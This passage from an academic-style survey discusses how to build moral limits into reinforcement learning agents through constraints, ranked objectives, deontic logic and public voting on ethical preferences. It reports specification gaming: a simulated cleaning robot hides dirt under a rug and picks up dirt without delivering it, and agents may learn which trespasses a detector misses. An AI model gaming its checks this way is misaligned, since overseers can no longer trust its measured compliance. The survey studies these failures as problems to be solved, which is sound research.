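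Roy and colleagues wrote in an article for Ubisoft that they did not modify the settings of the Lagrangian method for OpenWorld, but the appendices of their paper list different ones. The step size for the multipliers was 0.03 in the Arena and 0.00005 in OpenWorld, and the multipliers were updated once every 2,000 steps in the Arena and at every step in OpenWorld. These differences partly cancel out, because many small updates can move a multiplier as far as one large update. Still, designers may have to tune the algorithm's settings even though they no longer have to tune penalties.

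The experiments also do not directly compare constraints with penalties. The agents in the penalty search trained for 3 million steps, while those with several constraints trained for 10 million. The Lagrangian method also failed with five limits when it had no success constraint. The results show clearly that the success constraint matters, but they are weaker evidence that a thorough search for fixed penalties would fail with equally long training.

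Kim and colleagues provide separate evidence from real robots. They trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, using more than ten constraints on properties such as joint angles, joint speeds and gait. They needed only three reward terms and changed only one reward coefficient. They could read some of the limits from the robots' technical description files, and a limit on gait applied equally to large and small robots. They did not use the Lagrangian algorithm, so the benefit seems to come from stating limits in meaningful units.

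### From game rules to moral rules

Roy and colleagues' method could be useful for moral rules, though they make no moral claim, because people can discuss a permitted rate without knowing anything about rewards. Residents could debate whether couriers may cross gardens on 1% or 5% of trips, but they could hardly debate whether each crossing should carry a penalty of 3 or 4 points. Ramirez and colleagues add that a stated limit makes designers accountable. Anyone can check whether the agent meets the limit, and raising it is a visible decision, while lowering a penalty looks like routine tuning.

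Roy's doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), recommends constraints as the default way to specify what an agent should do. Training takes longer because the algorithm has to adjust the weights as well as the policy, but Roy judges from experience that designers save more time than this by redesigning the reward less often. Neither the earlier paper nor the thesis's discussion of it measures the time saved. The thesis also argues that an agent is less likely to exploit a gap in the specification when designers have to spell out each requirement.

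#### Detecting the behaviour

Each limit needs a program that detects the behaviour. Roy acknowledges that this is hard for some behaviours, such as playing a game in an entertaining way, which nobody can measure directly and people disagree about. A program can always check whether a game character is standing in lava. A courier robot can compare its position with a map of gardens, but the map doesn't show whether the owner has let it through. For a rule against deceiving or humiliating people, writing the detector may be most of the problem.

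Errors in the detector change how strict the limit is in practice. If a detector catches only four out of five trespasses, an agent that keeps the measured rate at 1% has a true rate of 1.25%. The gap will be larger if the agent learns which trespasses the detector misses. False alarms make the limit too strict. If the detector reports a trespass on 2% of innocent steps, even a perfectly behaved agent appears to exceed a 1% limit. There may be no policy that meets the limit, and the agent may give up its task in a useless attempt to comply.

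The detector also covers only the behaviours that the designer thought of. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot whose sensor could not tell clean floor from dirt hidden under a rug. The robot covered two of the four patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin. Osei then trained a second robot with a fixed penalty of 2 for each of the two ways of cheating, which were covering dirt and picking it up without delivering it. This robot covered no dirt and delivered two patches, but it picked up a third without delivering it. The improvement may not be due to the penalty alone, because the second robot also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Osei had also built the environment and knew both ways of cheating. If the robot had been able to push dirt outside the sensor's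 view, the penalty would not have discouraged it.

#### Breaking rules while learning

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that physical systems often need separate safeguards during and after training, because agents may break their limits while the multiplier is still adapting. Roy and colleagues deliberately did not address safety during training. A game character can walk through lava thousands of times without hurting anyone, but a courier robot trained in a real town would trespass in people's gardens early in its training.

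Training in simulation avoids this harm, but the agent may not comply in the real world. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a model may meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data, and note that penalties have the same weakness. The limit applies to a rate averaged over the situations the agent encounters, so a courier trained in a town where 2% of customers live behind a garden may comply there but, with the same policy, break the limit in a town where 20% do.

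#### Rules of different kinds

Roy's thesis also distinguishes flexible rules, such as being on time, from rules that people treat as absolute, such as not killing. Societies sometimes accept a breach of one person's rights to benefit many, for example when they take private land to build a bridge. Roy thinks an agent would need to know a lot about human values to recognise such cases. Permitted rates do not capture the difference between flexible and absolute rules well. A designer can set a limit of 5% for lateness and zero for killing, but if an agent cannot meet both limits, the method does not specify that it should be late rather than kill.

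## Ranking moral objectives or stating duties in logic

Thresholds don't determine which limit an agent should break when it cannot keep them all, so some researchers conclude that moral limits need more structure. Some rank an agent's objectives, so that a lower one counts only once the agent has done as well as it can on the higher ones. Others write duties as logical rules with conditions and exceptions.

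### Rewarding what people usually do

An early proposal used neither a ranking nor logic. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assume that most people behave ethically whatever they happen to be doing. Recordings of people out jogging or shopping could then teach a robot manners, even if nobody in them is doing the robot's job. The agent receives its ordinary reward plus a shaping term, which compares its policy with one estimated from the recordings:

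- If people almost never take an action and the agent is more likely to take it than they are, the agent pays a penalty.
- If people nearly always take an action and the agent is less likely to, the agent earns a bonus for it.
- In all other cases the term is zero.

The penalty or bonus grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

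In one test, a robot crossed a ten-by-ten room to fetch milk. There were 16 babies in the room, five of them crying, and the reward covered only the milk. The room has 48,620 shortest routes, so the robot could be considerate without going far out of its way. With ethics shaping, it comforted more of the crying babies and walked over fewer of the quiet ones. It even comforted more babies than the simulated people in the data, which were random walks that followed the right rule 95% of the time.

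The method treats unusual behaviour as wrong. Most people in a street never walk up to a stranger's front door, so the shaping term might penalise a courier for delivering parcels. The estimate of human policy also exaggerates small majorities. It assumes that each situation has exactly one right action and that each recorded choice is a 95% reliable vote for it, so every extra vote multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If six people turn left at a corner and four turn right, the odds in favour of left are 19², or 361 to 1, which makes turning right look like something people almost never do.

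### A weight large enough for one value

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, start from a written definition of a moral value. It contains norms, which forbid, permit or require actions, and a score from −1 to 1 for how blameworthy or praiseworthy each action is. They object to learning values by watching people because this reveals people's habits, which may not be ethical.

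Their example is an agent on its way to work that finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another agent, or take it to a bin, which is slower. The method has five steps:

1. Turn the value into an ethical reward. Breaking a norm earns −1, a praiseworthy action earns its score (1 for using the bin), and everything else earns 0.
2. Keep this apart from the ordinary reward, which is 20 at the destination and −1 elsewhere, and find every policy that is best for some positive weighting of the two.
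3. Pick out the policy with the highest ethical return and the runner-up.
4. Calculate the weight w on the ethical reward at which these two policies tie.
5. Choose a slightly larger w and train the agent on the ordinary reward plus w times the ethical reward.

Step 2 finds three policies in the rubbish example.

| Policy | Ordinary return | Ethical return | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
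| Avoids hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

Using the bin gives up 0.84 of ordinary return compared with the runner-up and gains 0.12 of ethical return, so w must exceed 0.84/0.12 = 7. With w = 7.1, an agent trained by Q-learning used the bin. Likewise, in the garden example, any penalty above 4 kept the courier on the road. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add a way to calculate the penalty, whereas MORAL sets its weights from a person's comparisons of runs.

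They prove that every best policy for the combined reward is ethical if certain conditions hold. The environment must be finite, the designer must be able to calculate before training what policies would earn in it, and the learner must find the best policy. There must also be at least one policy that breaks no norm and still earns as much praise as any policy can. Without such a policy, adding praise and blame together could make the ethical reward itself favour breaking a norm. For example, a courier that could help two people by cutting through a garden would lose 1 for trespassing but gain 2 for helping.

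Their definition of ethical behaviour is also very demanding. Using the bin is supererogatory, meaning good but not required, because the norm only forbids hitting the other agent. A weight of 6 would be enough to secure the norm, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require an ethical agent to earn as much praise as possible before it considers its own goal. Under this definition, a courier that earned praise for every stranger it helped would help strangers all day and deliver parcels only when doing so didn't reduce its praise. The researchers concede that the definition may seem too restrictive, but defend it as necessary for the guarantee.

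### Several values in order

When an agent has more than one value, the designer has to rank them. A lexicographic order compares policies by the first value, then by the second if they tie on the first, and so on. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, include the agent's own task in the order as the value of "achievement", which may not come first. They prove that in any finite environment, there are positive weights for which the best policy for the weighted sum of the values is also the best in the lexicographic order. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds such weights.

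They tested this on a simulated car, with safety ranked above comfort and comfort above achievement. Hitting a pedestrian lowered the safety score by 10 points, and driving over a bump lowered the comfort score by 10. A car rewarded only for reaching its destination averaged 10 for achievement, −20 for comfort and −7.5 for safety. With the calculated weights, the car avoided every pedestrian and bump, scoring 0 for both safety and comfort, but its achievement score fell to 6.

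The weights were 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, although safety ranked first. This caused no problem on a street where the car could avoid both bumps and pedestrians. On a street where it had to hit one or the other, the car would lose 7.5 points for hitting the bump and 5.5 for hitting the pedestrian. The guarantee therefore holds only for the environment in which the designer calculated the weights, and the designer has to recalculate them for a new one.

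*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) returns to a car with these three values and reports that its behaviour changes with the order of the values. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Multi-Agent Environments* (Rodríguez Soto, López Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2023) extends the single-value method to several agents. In a gathering game, the agents learned to make up for inequalities between them.

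The calculation soon becomes slow. The 2023 workshop paper on several values timed it on grids with one dimension for each value and seven positions in each dimension.

| Values | States | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Part of this growth comes from the test's design, since each new value also multiplies the number of states by seven. Finding the candidate policies takes nearly all the time. Once the designer has them, calculating the weights for a different order takes about a hundredth of a second.

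### Ranking without weights

An agent can also follow a lexicographic order directly. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines this with some slack. Its definition starts with all policies and keeps those within a tolerance ε₁ of the best on the first objective. From these it keeps the ones within ε₂ of the best on the second objective, and so on down the list.

In the garden example, suppose avoiding trespass ranks above delivery pay. The lowest possible trespass rate is 0, so a tolerance of 0.1 keeps every policy that trespasses on up to 10% of trips, and the best-paid of these trespasses on exactly 10%. A CMDP with a threshold of 10% gives the same answer. The two methods differ when some trespass is unavoidable. If the courier must deliver every parcel and 15% of customers live behind a garden, no policy meets the 10% threshold, so the CMDP has no solution.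 The ranking still has one, because it measures the tolerance from the lowest achievable rate, but it allows trespass on up to 25% of trips. Residents might prefer the CMDP here, because it would show that their limit can't be met.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue that a CMDP cannot express an ordering between objectives. This is true if the designer must fix the thresholds in advance, but a designer who first works out the lowest achievable cost can set the threshold there and obtain the same policy as a strict ranking.

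A strict ranking with no tolerance can leave the lower objectives with no influence. Every trip carries some risk to pedestrians, so a courier that put their safety strictly first would never leave the depot. Allowing a tolerance solves this, but someone then has to choose its size, as with a threshold.

Learning such policies is also harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier methods had no guarantees and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Ordinary methods rely on the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it but does not hold for ranked objectives. Tercan and Prabhu suggest fixes and a new algorithm that they say could solve these problems.

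### Obligations as logical formulas

Some duties concern the order in which things happen. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) gives the example of a robot that helps an elderly person at home. Breakfast usually follows the shower, and medication follows breakfast except on fasting days. A reward for finishing quickly would encourage the robot to reorder these tasks, and a reward that balances all the expectations is hard to design.

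They write such duties in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The content of an obligation is a formula about what should happen, such as

P≥0.85 (¬hazard U goal),

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". It requires that, with a probability of at least 85%, the agent stays away from the hazard until it reaches the goal. A deontic operator in front of the formula turns it into the statement that the agent ought to see to it that this is so. In the logic they use, an agent ought to bring about whatever would be true if it acted in the best way. Each obligation therefore implies a hidden reward that takes priority over the agent's mission, although the designer never has to write that reward down.

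The algorithm searches for a well-paid policy among those that satisfy the formula:

1. Start with a policy that satisfies it, found by making its probability as high as possible.
2. At each state, calculate for every available action the probability that the formula will hold if the agent takes that action and then follows the current policy.
3. Discard the actions for which this probability is below the required level.
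4. Of the remaining actions, switch to the one with the highest expected reward, if it improves on the current one.
5. Repeat until a full pass through the states changes nothing.

Makarova and Abbas prove that the search ends at a local optimum, where no permitted change of action in a single state would raise the reward. The search must stop because every switch raises the reward and there are only finitely many deterministic policies. It can miss a much better policy if reaching it takes several changes at once. In a problem with six states, the search stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, while the best permitted policy had a value of 78.71. Adding random switches helps the search escape local optima, but with a formula like the one above, even the best setting found the true optimum in only 42 of 100 runs.

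The proof also includes the claim that every intermediate policy satisfies the obligation, but the algorithm as written does not ensure this. Suppose a courier must have at least a 50% chance of completing its trip without trespassing. Half of all trips fail at the first corner whatever the courier does, and the rest are certain to succeed under its current policy. At the second corner, step 3 would accept a higher-reward action that succeeds 60% of the time, because 60% is above 50%. The chance of success for the whole trip would then fall to 30%.

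### Default rules and learned customs

A formula of this kind does not specify what an agent should do when two duties conflict, and Makarova and Abbas set such conflicts aside. Dargasz's bridge agent handles them with default rules, which hold unless a stronger rule overrides them. Each rule derives a duty from a fact, such as that someone is in the water. When the agent cannot fulfil two duties at once, it uses a priority order to choose between them. The moral judge's corrections can add a rule or change the order.

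In the first tests, the agent learned its duties from such corrections and acted on them. But the judge was a program with built-in rules, so the tests show that an agent can learn rules that somebody has already written. Reasoning from rules also doesn't ensure that the rules are good. Dargasz suggests that an agent which ranked rescue higher, and so pushed one person off the bridge to save another, would arguably be morally justified because it acted on reasons. Many people would disagree, and would at least want to know how likely the rescue was to succeed. The thesis discusses a possible weakness of the approach, which is that it neglects consequences and their probabilities.

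Many social expectations have never been written down. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) combines mandatory rules, such as traffic laws, with customs that a model learns from data. If the agent chooses an action that the rules forbid, the system carries out the closest permitted one instead. The agent may depart from a custom, but this lowers its "reputation", a number between 0 and 1 that recovers only gradually. The system multiplies positive rewards by the reputation, so an agent whose reputation has fallen to 0 gets no positive reward until it has behaved well for a while.

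Varys and colleagues compared three agents with simulated human drivers at a simulated road junction. The human drivers left the junction after 217 to 225 time steps. An agent with both rules and customs took about 225 steps, and its driving did not differ significantly from theirs (p = 0.42). An agent with only rules accelerated abruptly and finished in about 150 steps. An agent with only customs accelerated like the human drivers but did not give way at the junction. It had no means of telling a custom from a safety rule, and its failure to give way is the strongest evidence here for having at least two ranks. The match with the human drivers is weaker evidence, because the researchers tried three recovery speeds for the reputation and only the slowest produced the match.

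### Duties that follow a violation

A low reputation makes the agent's work less rewarding, but it doesn't require the agent to make amends. Ordinary morality often requires this of people. Someone who breaks a promise should apologise, and a driver who hits a parked car should leave a note. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations, because they apply only once another duty has been broken.

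Suppose a courier must stay out of a garden. If it goes in anyway, it must ring the bell and confess, and if it stays out, it must not disturb the residents. Whether it should ring at the front door therefore depends on whether it has been in the garden. A plain cost function can't make this distinction because it depends only on the courier's current location and action. Penalizing ringing discourages a courier that entered the garden from confessing, while penalizing not ringing encourages one that stayed out to disturb the residents.

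The designer can solve part of this by adding a record of past trespasses to the state. The courier could then incur a cost of 1 for each trespass and 1 for each failure to own up. But the total does not separate the two duties, because a courier that enters two gardens and owns up both times has the same cost of 2 as one that enters a single garden and says nothing. Two separate costs would distinguish them, but a limit on silent trespasses per trip would not limit the share of trespasses that the courier hides. If silent trespasses are allowed on 10% of trips, a courier that trespasses on one trip in ten may keep quiet every time.

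Stating duties in logic isn't automatically better. A designer might require the courier to stay out of the garden and to own up if it goes in. Once it goes in, the combined requirement has failed, even if the courier then owns up. The algorithm of Makarova and Abbas allows every action in a state from which the formula can no longer hold, so the courier could then do anything. Varys and colleagues cite a related concern that linear temporal logic, a language often used for safety rules in reinforcement learning, may be unable to capture some systems of norms.

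The supervisor that Neufeld and colleagues placed over their Pac-Man agents is better suited to such duties. It records events and uses a theorem prover to work out which moves comply with the norms at each step. The prover works in defeasible deontic logic, in which rules can have exceptions. It can use "the courier has entered the garden" as one of the facts from which it derives a duty to own up. The supervisor can be added to a trained policy, and its rules can change without retraining. However, as with switching policies at the last moment, the underlying policy has not learned to plan around the rules, so the agent may already be trapped.

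### When the right order depends on the case

In all these methods, someone must supply the values, the rules or the order, except for customs that an agent can learn from data. Even a well-chosen order may suit only some situations. The 2023 workshop paper gives the example of medical ethics, where autonomy, beneficence, avoiding harm and justice are in principle equally important, and their priority depends on the application. Similarly, a courier that always puts staying out of private gardens above punctuality behaves well when delivering books, but it would take the longer route even with an urgent dose of insulin.

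A designer could prepare several rankings, since recalculating the weights for a new one is quick, but would also need a rule for switching between them. Default rules allow exceptions more naturally, and a judge could teach the courier that urgent medicine overrides the rule about gardens. But the agent still has to be given each exception, and ten duties form 45 pairs that might conflict, even before considering the circumstances. A judge who corrects the agent case by case can settle only the conflicts that come up.

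## Can popular preference say what is forbidden?

A designer who doesn't know which duties an agent should have could ask the public. This is technically possible, since Noothigattu and colleagues built a voting system that turns millions of answers into one decision about what a car without brakes should do. But critics question whether voting is a good way to find moral limits. Some argue that no number of answers can show that a choice is right. Others would let people vote but doubt that the vote treats minorities fairly, or that people's answers are steady enough to rely on.

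### What dilemma data measure

LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that researchers who test machines on trolley problems misunderstand what the problems are for. A machine learning benchmark consists of a dataset and a score. This works for recognising images, because each picture has a correct label. In the Moral Machine data, the label is whatever most respondents chose, so a car with a perfect score would only have matched majority opinion.

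Philosophers didn't design these dilemmas to have correct answers either. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 in an article about abortion. Most people think it is permissible to divert a trolley from five people towards one, but not to push someone in front of it, although both actions kill one person and save five. Foot explained this by arguing that duties not to harm usually outweigh duties to help. Her principle would explain these intuitions for people who have them, but people with other intuitions haven't failed a test. LaCroix therefore calls it a category mistake to treat agreement with respondents as proof of ethical behaviour, and warns that such agreement could become an industry standard for calling a car "ethical".

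An anti-realist, who thinks there are no objective moral facts, might reply that social acceptability is therefore the best available measure. LaCroix accepts this but considers it beside the point, because researchers often present a fact about society as if it were a fact about ethics.

This argument is compatible with voting. An election may be a fair way to choose a candidate even though it doesn't prove that the winner is the best one, and a designer could defend a vote on dilemmas on the same grounds. But the argument does rule out treating the result as proof of what is permissible. If 80% of respondents said that couriers may cross private gardens, that would show that most people accept the practice, not that the owners have no right to complain.

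### The missing premise

In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), Kim, Donaldson and Hooker trace the problem to the naturalistic fallacy, the attempt to derive what ought to be from what is. Their simplest example starts from the premise that few people are honest and concludes that dishonesty is ethical. Adding the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human values would make such arguments valid, but they reject that premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery.

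Designers could keep bad behaviour out of the data, but then they would be relying on their own principles and would have to defend them. The Moral Machine's scenarios, for instance, do not mention race, so before anyone voted, the designers had already prevented the system from choosing victims by race. Kim and colleagues argue that this omission makes the results a poor description of societies in which racial bias is common, and that the other preferences in the data still need ethical scrutiny.

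Kim and colleagues want ethics to supply conditions that an action must meet, and observation to show whether it meets them. They propose three principles:

- An agent's reasons must still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. An ambulance crew that uses its siren on every trip, urgent or not, relies on other drivers giving way. If all crews did this, drivers would probably start to ignore sirens, and a survey of drivers could help to check.
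- Among the actions that satisfy the other two principles, the agent must choose one that it can rationally expect to do the most good. Pulling into traffic without waiting for a gap is dangerous where drivers don't expect it but can be acceptable where they do.
- An agent must not knowingly make another person's ethical plans impossible without informed consent. If a pedestrian runs into the road, the driver must brake even with another car close behind. Failing to brake is certain to kill or badly injure the pedestrian, while the car behind might stop in time.

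In the first two cases, public opinion matters because it affects what will happen, and not because it makes an action right.

The braking example also shows a weakness in the test. An action passes if a harmless outcome is possible, however unlikely, so the driver would apparently have to brake even if a fatal crash with a full car behind were 99% likely. And if every available action is certain to kill someone, every action seems to fail. The voting system is meant to settle these dilemmas, so the three principles cannot simply replace it.

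### How averaging treats a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, instead ask whether averaging people's preference weights shares power fairly. Their model has a majority group and a minority group, and the minority makes up a share α of the population. Everyone in a group has the same weights, represented as a vector of length 1. Only the vector's direction affects how a person ranks two options, and the difference between the options is equally likely to point in any direction. The two groups therefore disagree about half of all pairs if their vectors are at right angles, and about every pair if their vectors are opposite.

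The averaged arrow lies somewhere between the two. The minority's share of the disputed cases is

(angle between the average and the majority) ÷ (angle between the two groups).

For a 30% minority at right angles to the majority, the average lies at an angle whose tangent is 0.3/0.7, or about 23° from the majority's arrow. The minority therefore wins 23/90, or 26%, of the disputes. Its share falls as the disagreement grows:

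| Angle between the groups | Pairs they disagree about | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

So the minority loses most heavily when it has most to object to. (In the earlier three-voter example, a minority overruled the majority because its weights were larger. Arrows of equal length exclude that.)

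These figures assume that everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always cancel the minority's influence by misreporting its views. Suppose 70% of people care only about the number of lives saved, and 30% report caring only about whether pedestrians are crossing legally. If the majority tilts its arrow by about 25°, pretending to favour people who cross illegally, the average matches the majority's true view. At a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, where neither group could gain by changing only its own report, the majority wins every dispute. This equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups' true preferences is below 180° − sin⁻¹(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share of the population. The limit is about 155° for a 30% minority and 125° for a 45% minority. At larger angles, no pair of fixed reports is stable, because one group can always do better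 by changing its own.

Visitors to the Moral Machine website had little reason to lie and could not know how a million others would answer. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that people can vote strategically without conspiring if they know the average and the sizes of the groups. That knowledge is more plausible among a few hundred residents voting on a local courier's rules. Real populations also have more than two groups, so the percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. But the loss of influence occurs even when everyone votes honestly.

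### When raters and a rule disagree

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to teach an agent a utilitarian rule using human feedback. In each of 200 written scenarios, a crash is imminent and a car can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. A codebook gives the utilitarian answer as the action that harms the fewest pedestrians: left in 100 scenarios, straight on in 60 and right in 40. Separately, two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied the ethical theories involved, compared pairs of runs and picked the more ethically appropriate one. A Bradley–Terry model turned their choices into a reward, which was weighted 0.7 in the agent's total reward, with a fixed safety reward weighted 0.3.

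After two million training steps on 160 of the scenarios, the agent gave the codebook's answer in 42.5% of the other 40. In about half of all scenarios it chose self-sacrifice instead of following the rule, and the raters had tended to reward self-sacrifice. When Mbrice and colleagues trained the agent on the environment's reward alone, without human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the first agent had learned how people practise ethics rather than how philosophers define it.

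The evidence is weaker than that. The agent trained on feedback swerved right but never left, and neither admiration for self-sacrifice nor reluctance to redirect harm explains why it would avoid only one side. Mbrice and colleagues also describe the learned reward as overfitting to noise in the raters' answers, rather than faithfully learning their preferences. An agent that always swerved left would have matched the codebook in half of the 200 scenarios. The two accuracy figures are not directly comparable either, because a single test of 40 scenarios cannot produce a score of 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues also acknowledge that two raters cannot represent people in general.

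The study doesn't show whether the raters or the codebook was at fault. The raters were asked to judge what was ethically appropriate, so departing from the codebook was not a mistake in their task. The codebook is also open to criticism, because it picks the action that harms the fewest pedestrians, whereas utilitarianism also counts the people in the car. But the raters may have been wrong too. If they preferred staying on course merely because swerving feels more like killing, following their preference would mean that some people die for a poor reason. Measuring accuracy against the codebook can't settle this, because every departure from the codebook is scored as an error.

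Designers who have already chosen a rule should not expect to teach it through the judgements of people who have never agreed to it. The fixed safety reward, which Mbrice and colleagues describe as encoding hard constraints, does not protect the rule either, because it is one term in a weighted sum and the learned reward can outweigh it.

### When people change their answers

A designer who decides to follow people's judgements has to know which ones to follow. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 participants in the analysis, people departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time in three cases where nearly everyone agreed, but 12–14% of the time in three controversial cases. The maximum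 possible on this measure is 50%. Only five participants answered every repeated question the same way each time. Haste doesn't seem to explain these changes, because people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session. The predictions of two models of the same person matched on about 80% of possible comparisons, while those of models of two different people matched on about 73%. Part of the mismatch is fitting error, since predictions from models of a simulated respondent who followed a fixed rule matched on only about 89%.

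*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed a larger group of 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the question, and more often when it involved many trade-offs. Some gradually relied on fewer facts about the patients, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each fact. Models trained on each person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. In the least stable group, errors generally increased as people answered more questions after the model was trained.

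Choices alone don't show why someone has started choosing differently. A person who considers fewer facts after 200 questions may have worked out what matters or may be tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, which requires asking people for their reasons.

Unstable preferences also make it harder to choose which questions to ask people. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) points out that methods that pick the most informative questions, as *MORAL* does, often assume stable preferences. *MORAL* coped well with random errors in simulated answers, but real people waver most over close calls, and those may be the questions such methods pick.

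In a large vote, random changes in people's answers partly cancel out, but only if both sides waver equally. Suppose 55% of people prefer option A but vote for option B one time in five, while the other 45% always vote for B. Option A then gets only 44% of the votes.

The near-unanimous cases are more encouraging because they suggest the public could reliably identify at least some clear wrongs. But these participants were choosing who should get a kidney, not saying what is forbidden. Boerstler and colleagues cite a more relevant test by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8–20% of participants changed their verdict on whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others. Even stable agreement would not answer the objection about slavery.

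### Asking people who know the subject

Noothigattu and colleagues concede that visitors to the Moral Machine website may be poorly informed or not think for long enough. One remedy is to ask better-informed people more questions. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) did this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Over a year, 23 donors, volunteers, staff and representatives of recipient organisations took part, and 15 of them completed every individual session.

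Each participant first made 40–50 comparisons between possible recipients, based on factors such as travel time and local poverty. Many then wrote their own scoring rules, and 13 made another 50–100 comparisons. When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the recipients and a Borda count combines the rankings. A staff member sees the top twelve and makes the final choice. In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency.

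Noothigattu and colleagues reported early on that the models predicted roughly 90% of people's choices. The later results in *WeBuildAI* are more uneven. The learned models of 14 participants predicted between 56% and 94% of each person's answers to 50 new comparisons, with an average of 83%. This is still good evidence that informed people who answer many questions are consistent enough for a model to learn their preferences.

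Predicting people's choices accurately doesn't answer the objection that choices are not principles. One participant, the director of a shelter and food pantry, raised this objection himself. A learned model predicted 90% of his answers, while the rule he wrote matched only 76%. He still chose the rule because he thought policy should rest on principles, not case-by-case decisions.

Whose knowledge counts also matters, and the people who eat the food took no part. Lee and colleagues explain that, for privacy reasons, the charity had no contact details for these people, and that they generally knew nothing about how the donations were organised, so staff at the recipient organisations represented them. Nearly all the participants thought that votes should depend on people's roles, and the weights they proposed gave three members of the charity's staff 46% of the total. *Scaling Participation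 in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests, but does not implement, a similar vote for AI systems built from many contributors' models. The people affected by such a system would have no vote unless they had also contributed a model.

Finally, the charity was choosing among acceptable recipients. If one participant believed an option was forbidden, the Borda count would treat this as a low ranking on one ballot, and enough high rankings on other ballots would outweigh it.

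### Putting principles above the vote

A designer can instead exclude some options before the vote. Noothigattu and colleagues would apply legal and ethical principles first and use the vote only to choose among the remaining options. This answers the objection about slavery, because a majority cannot choose an option that the principles have already excluded.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless object to a similar proposal, in which ethical rules constrain what a machine learns from observing people. They argue that if the machine still learns norms within those limits, it commits the same fallacy on a smaller scale, and that if it learns only facts, it cannot infer from them what it ought to do.

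This objection seems too strong. A designer can openly add the premise that, among permissible options, a machine should do what the people affected prefer. That premise needs a defence, but slavery is no longer a counterexample, because it is not a permissible option. Kim and colleagues' own scheme works in much the same way. It maximises utility only among actions that pass their other two tests, and they allow that preferences may be a rough guide to utility. In a CMDP, the agent likewise maximises reward only among policies that satisfy the constraints.

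The drawback is that the vote no longer determines what is forbidden. Somebody else has to decide, and the reason for voting was that people lacked agreed principles. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, not to identify the true ones. The public could still contribute. For example, a courier company could ask residents whether its couriers may enter gardens without permission, and why, instead of inferring a rule from choices between late parcels and trampled lawns. Feffer and colleagues similarly recommend debate alongside voting. However, some residents may still reject the principle after a long discussion, and then the problem of the minority returns.

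### A share of the decisions or a veto

Feffer and colleagues consider other ways to combine people's weights. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in their two-group model, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. A 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying. Critics usually object that this leaves too much to chance, and Ecoffet and Lehman rejected choosing moral theories at random for a similar reason.

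Proportional shares work best for things that can be divided. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), members of a citizens' committee vote on how much of a budget should follow individual votes and how much should go to shared priorities, and an algorithm then allocates the funds proportionally. A prohibition can't be divided like a budget. If 30% of residents believe that couriers must never enter private gardens, a courier who stays out in 30% of the disputed cases has not respected their view.

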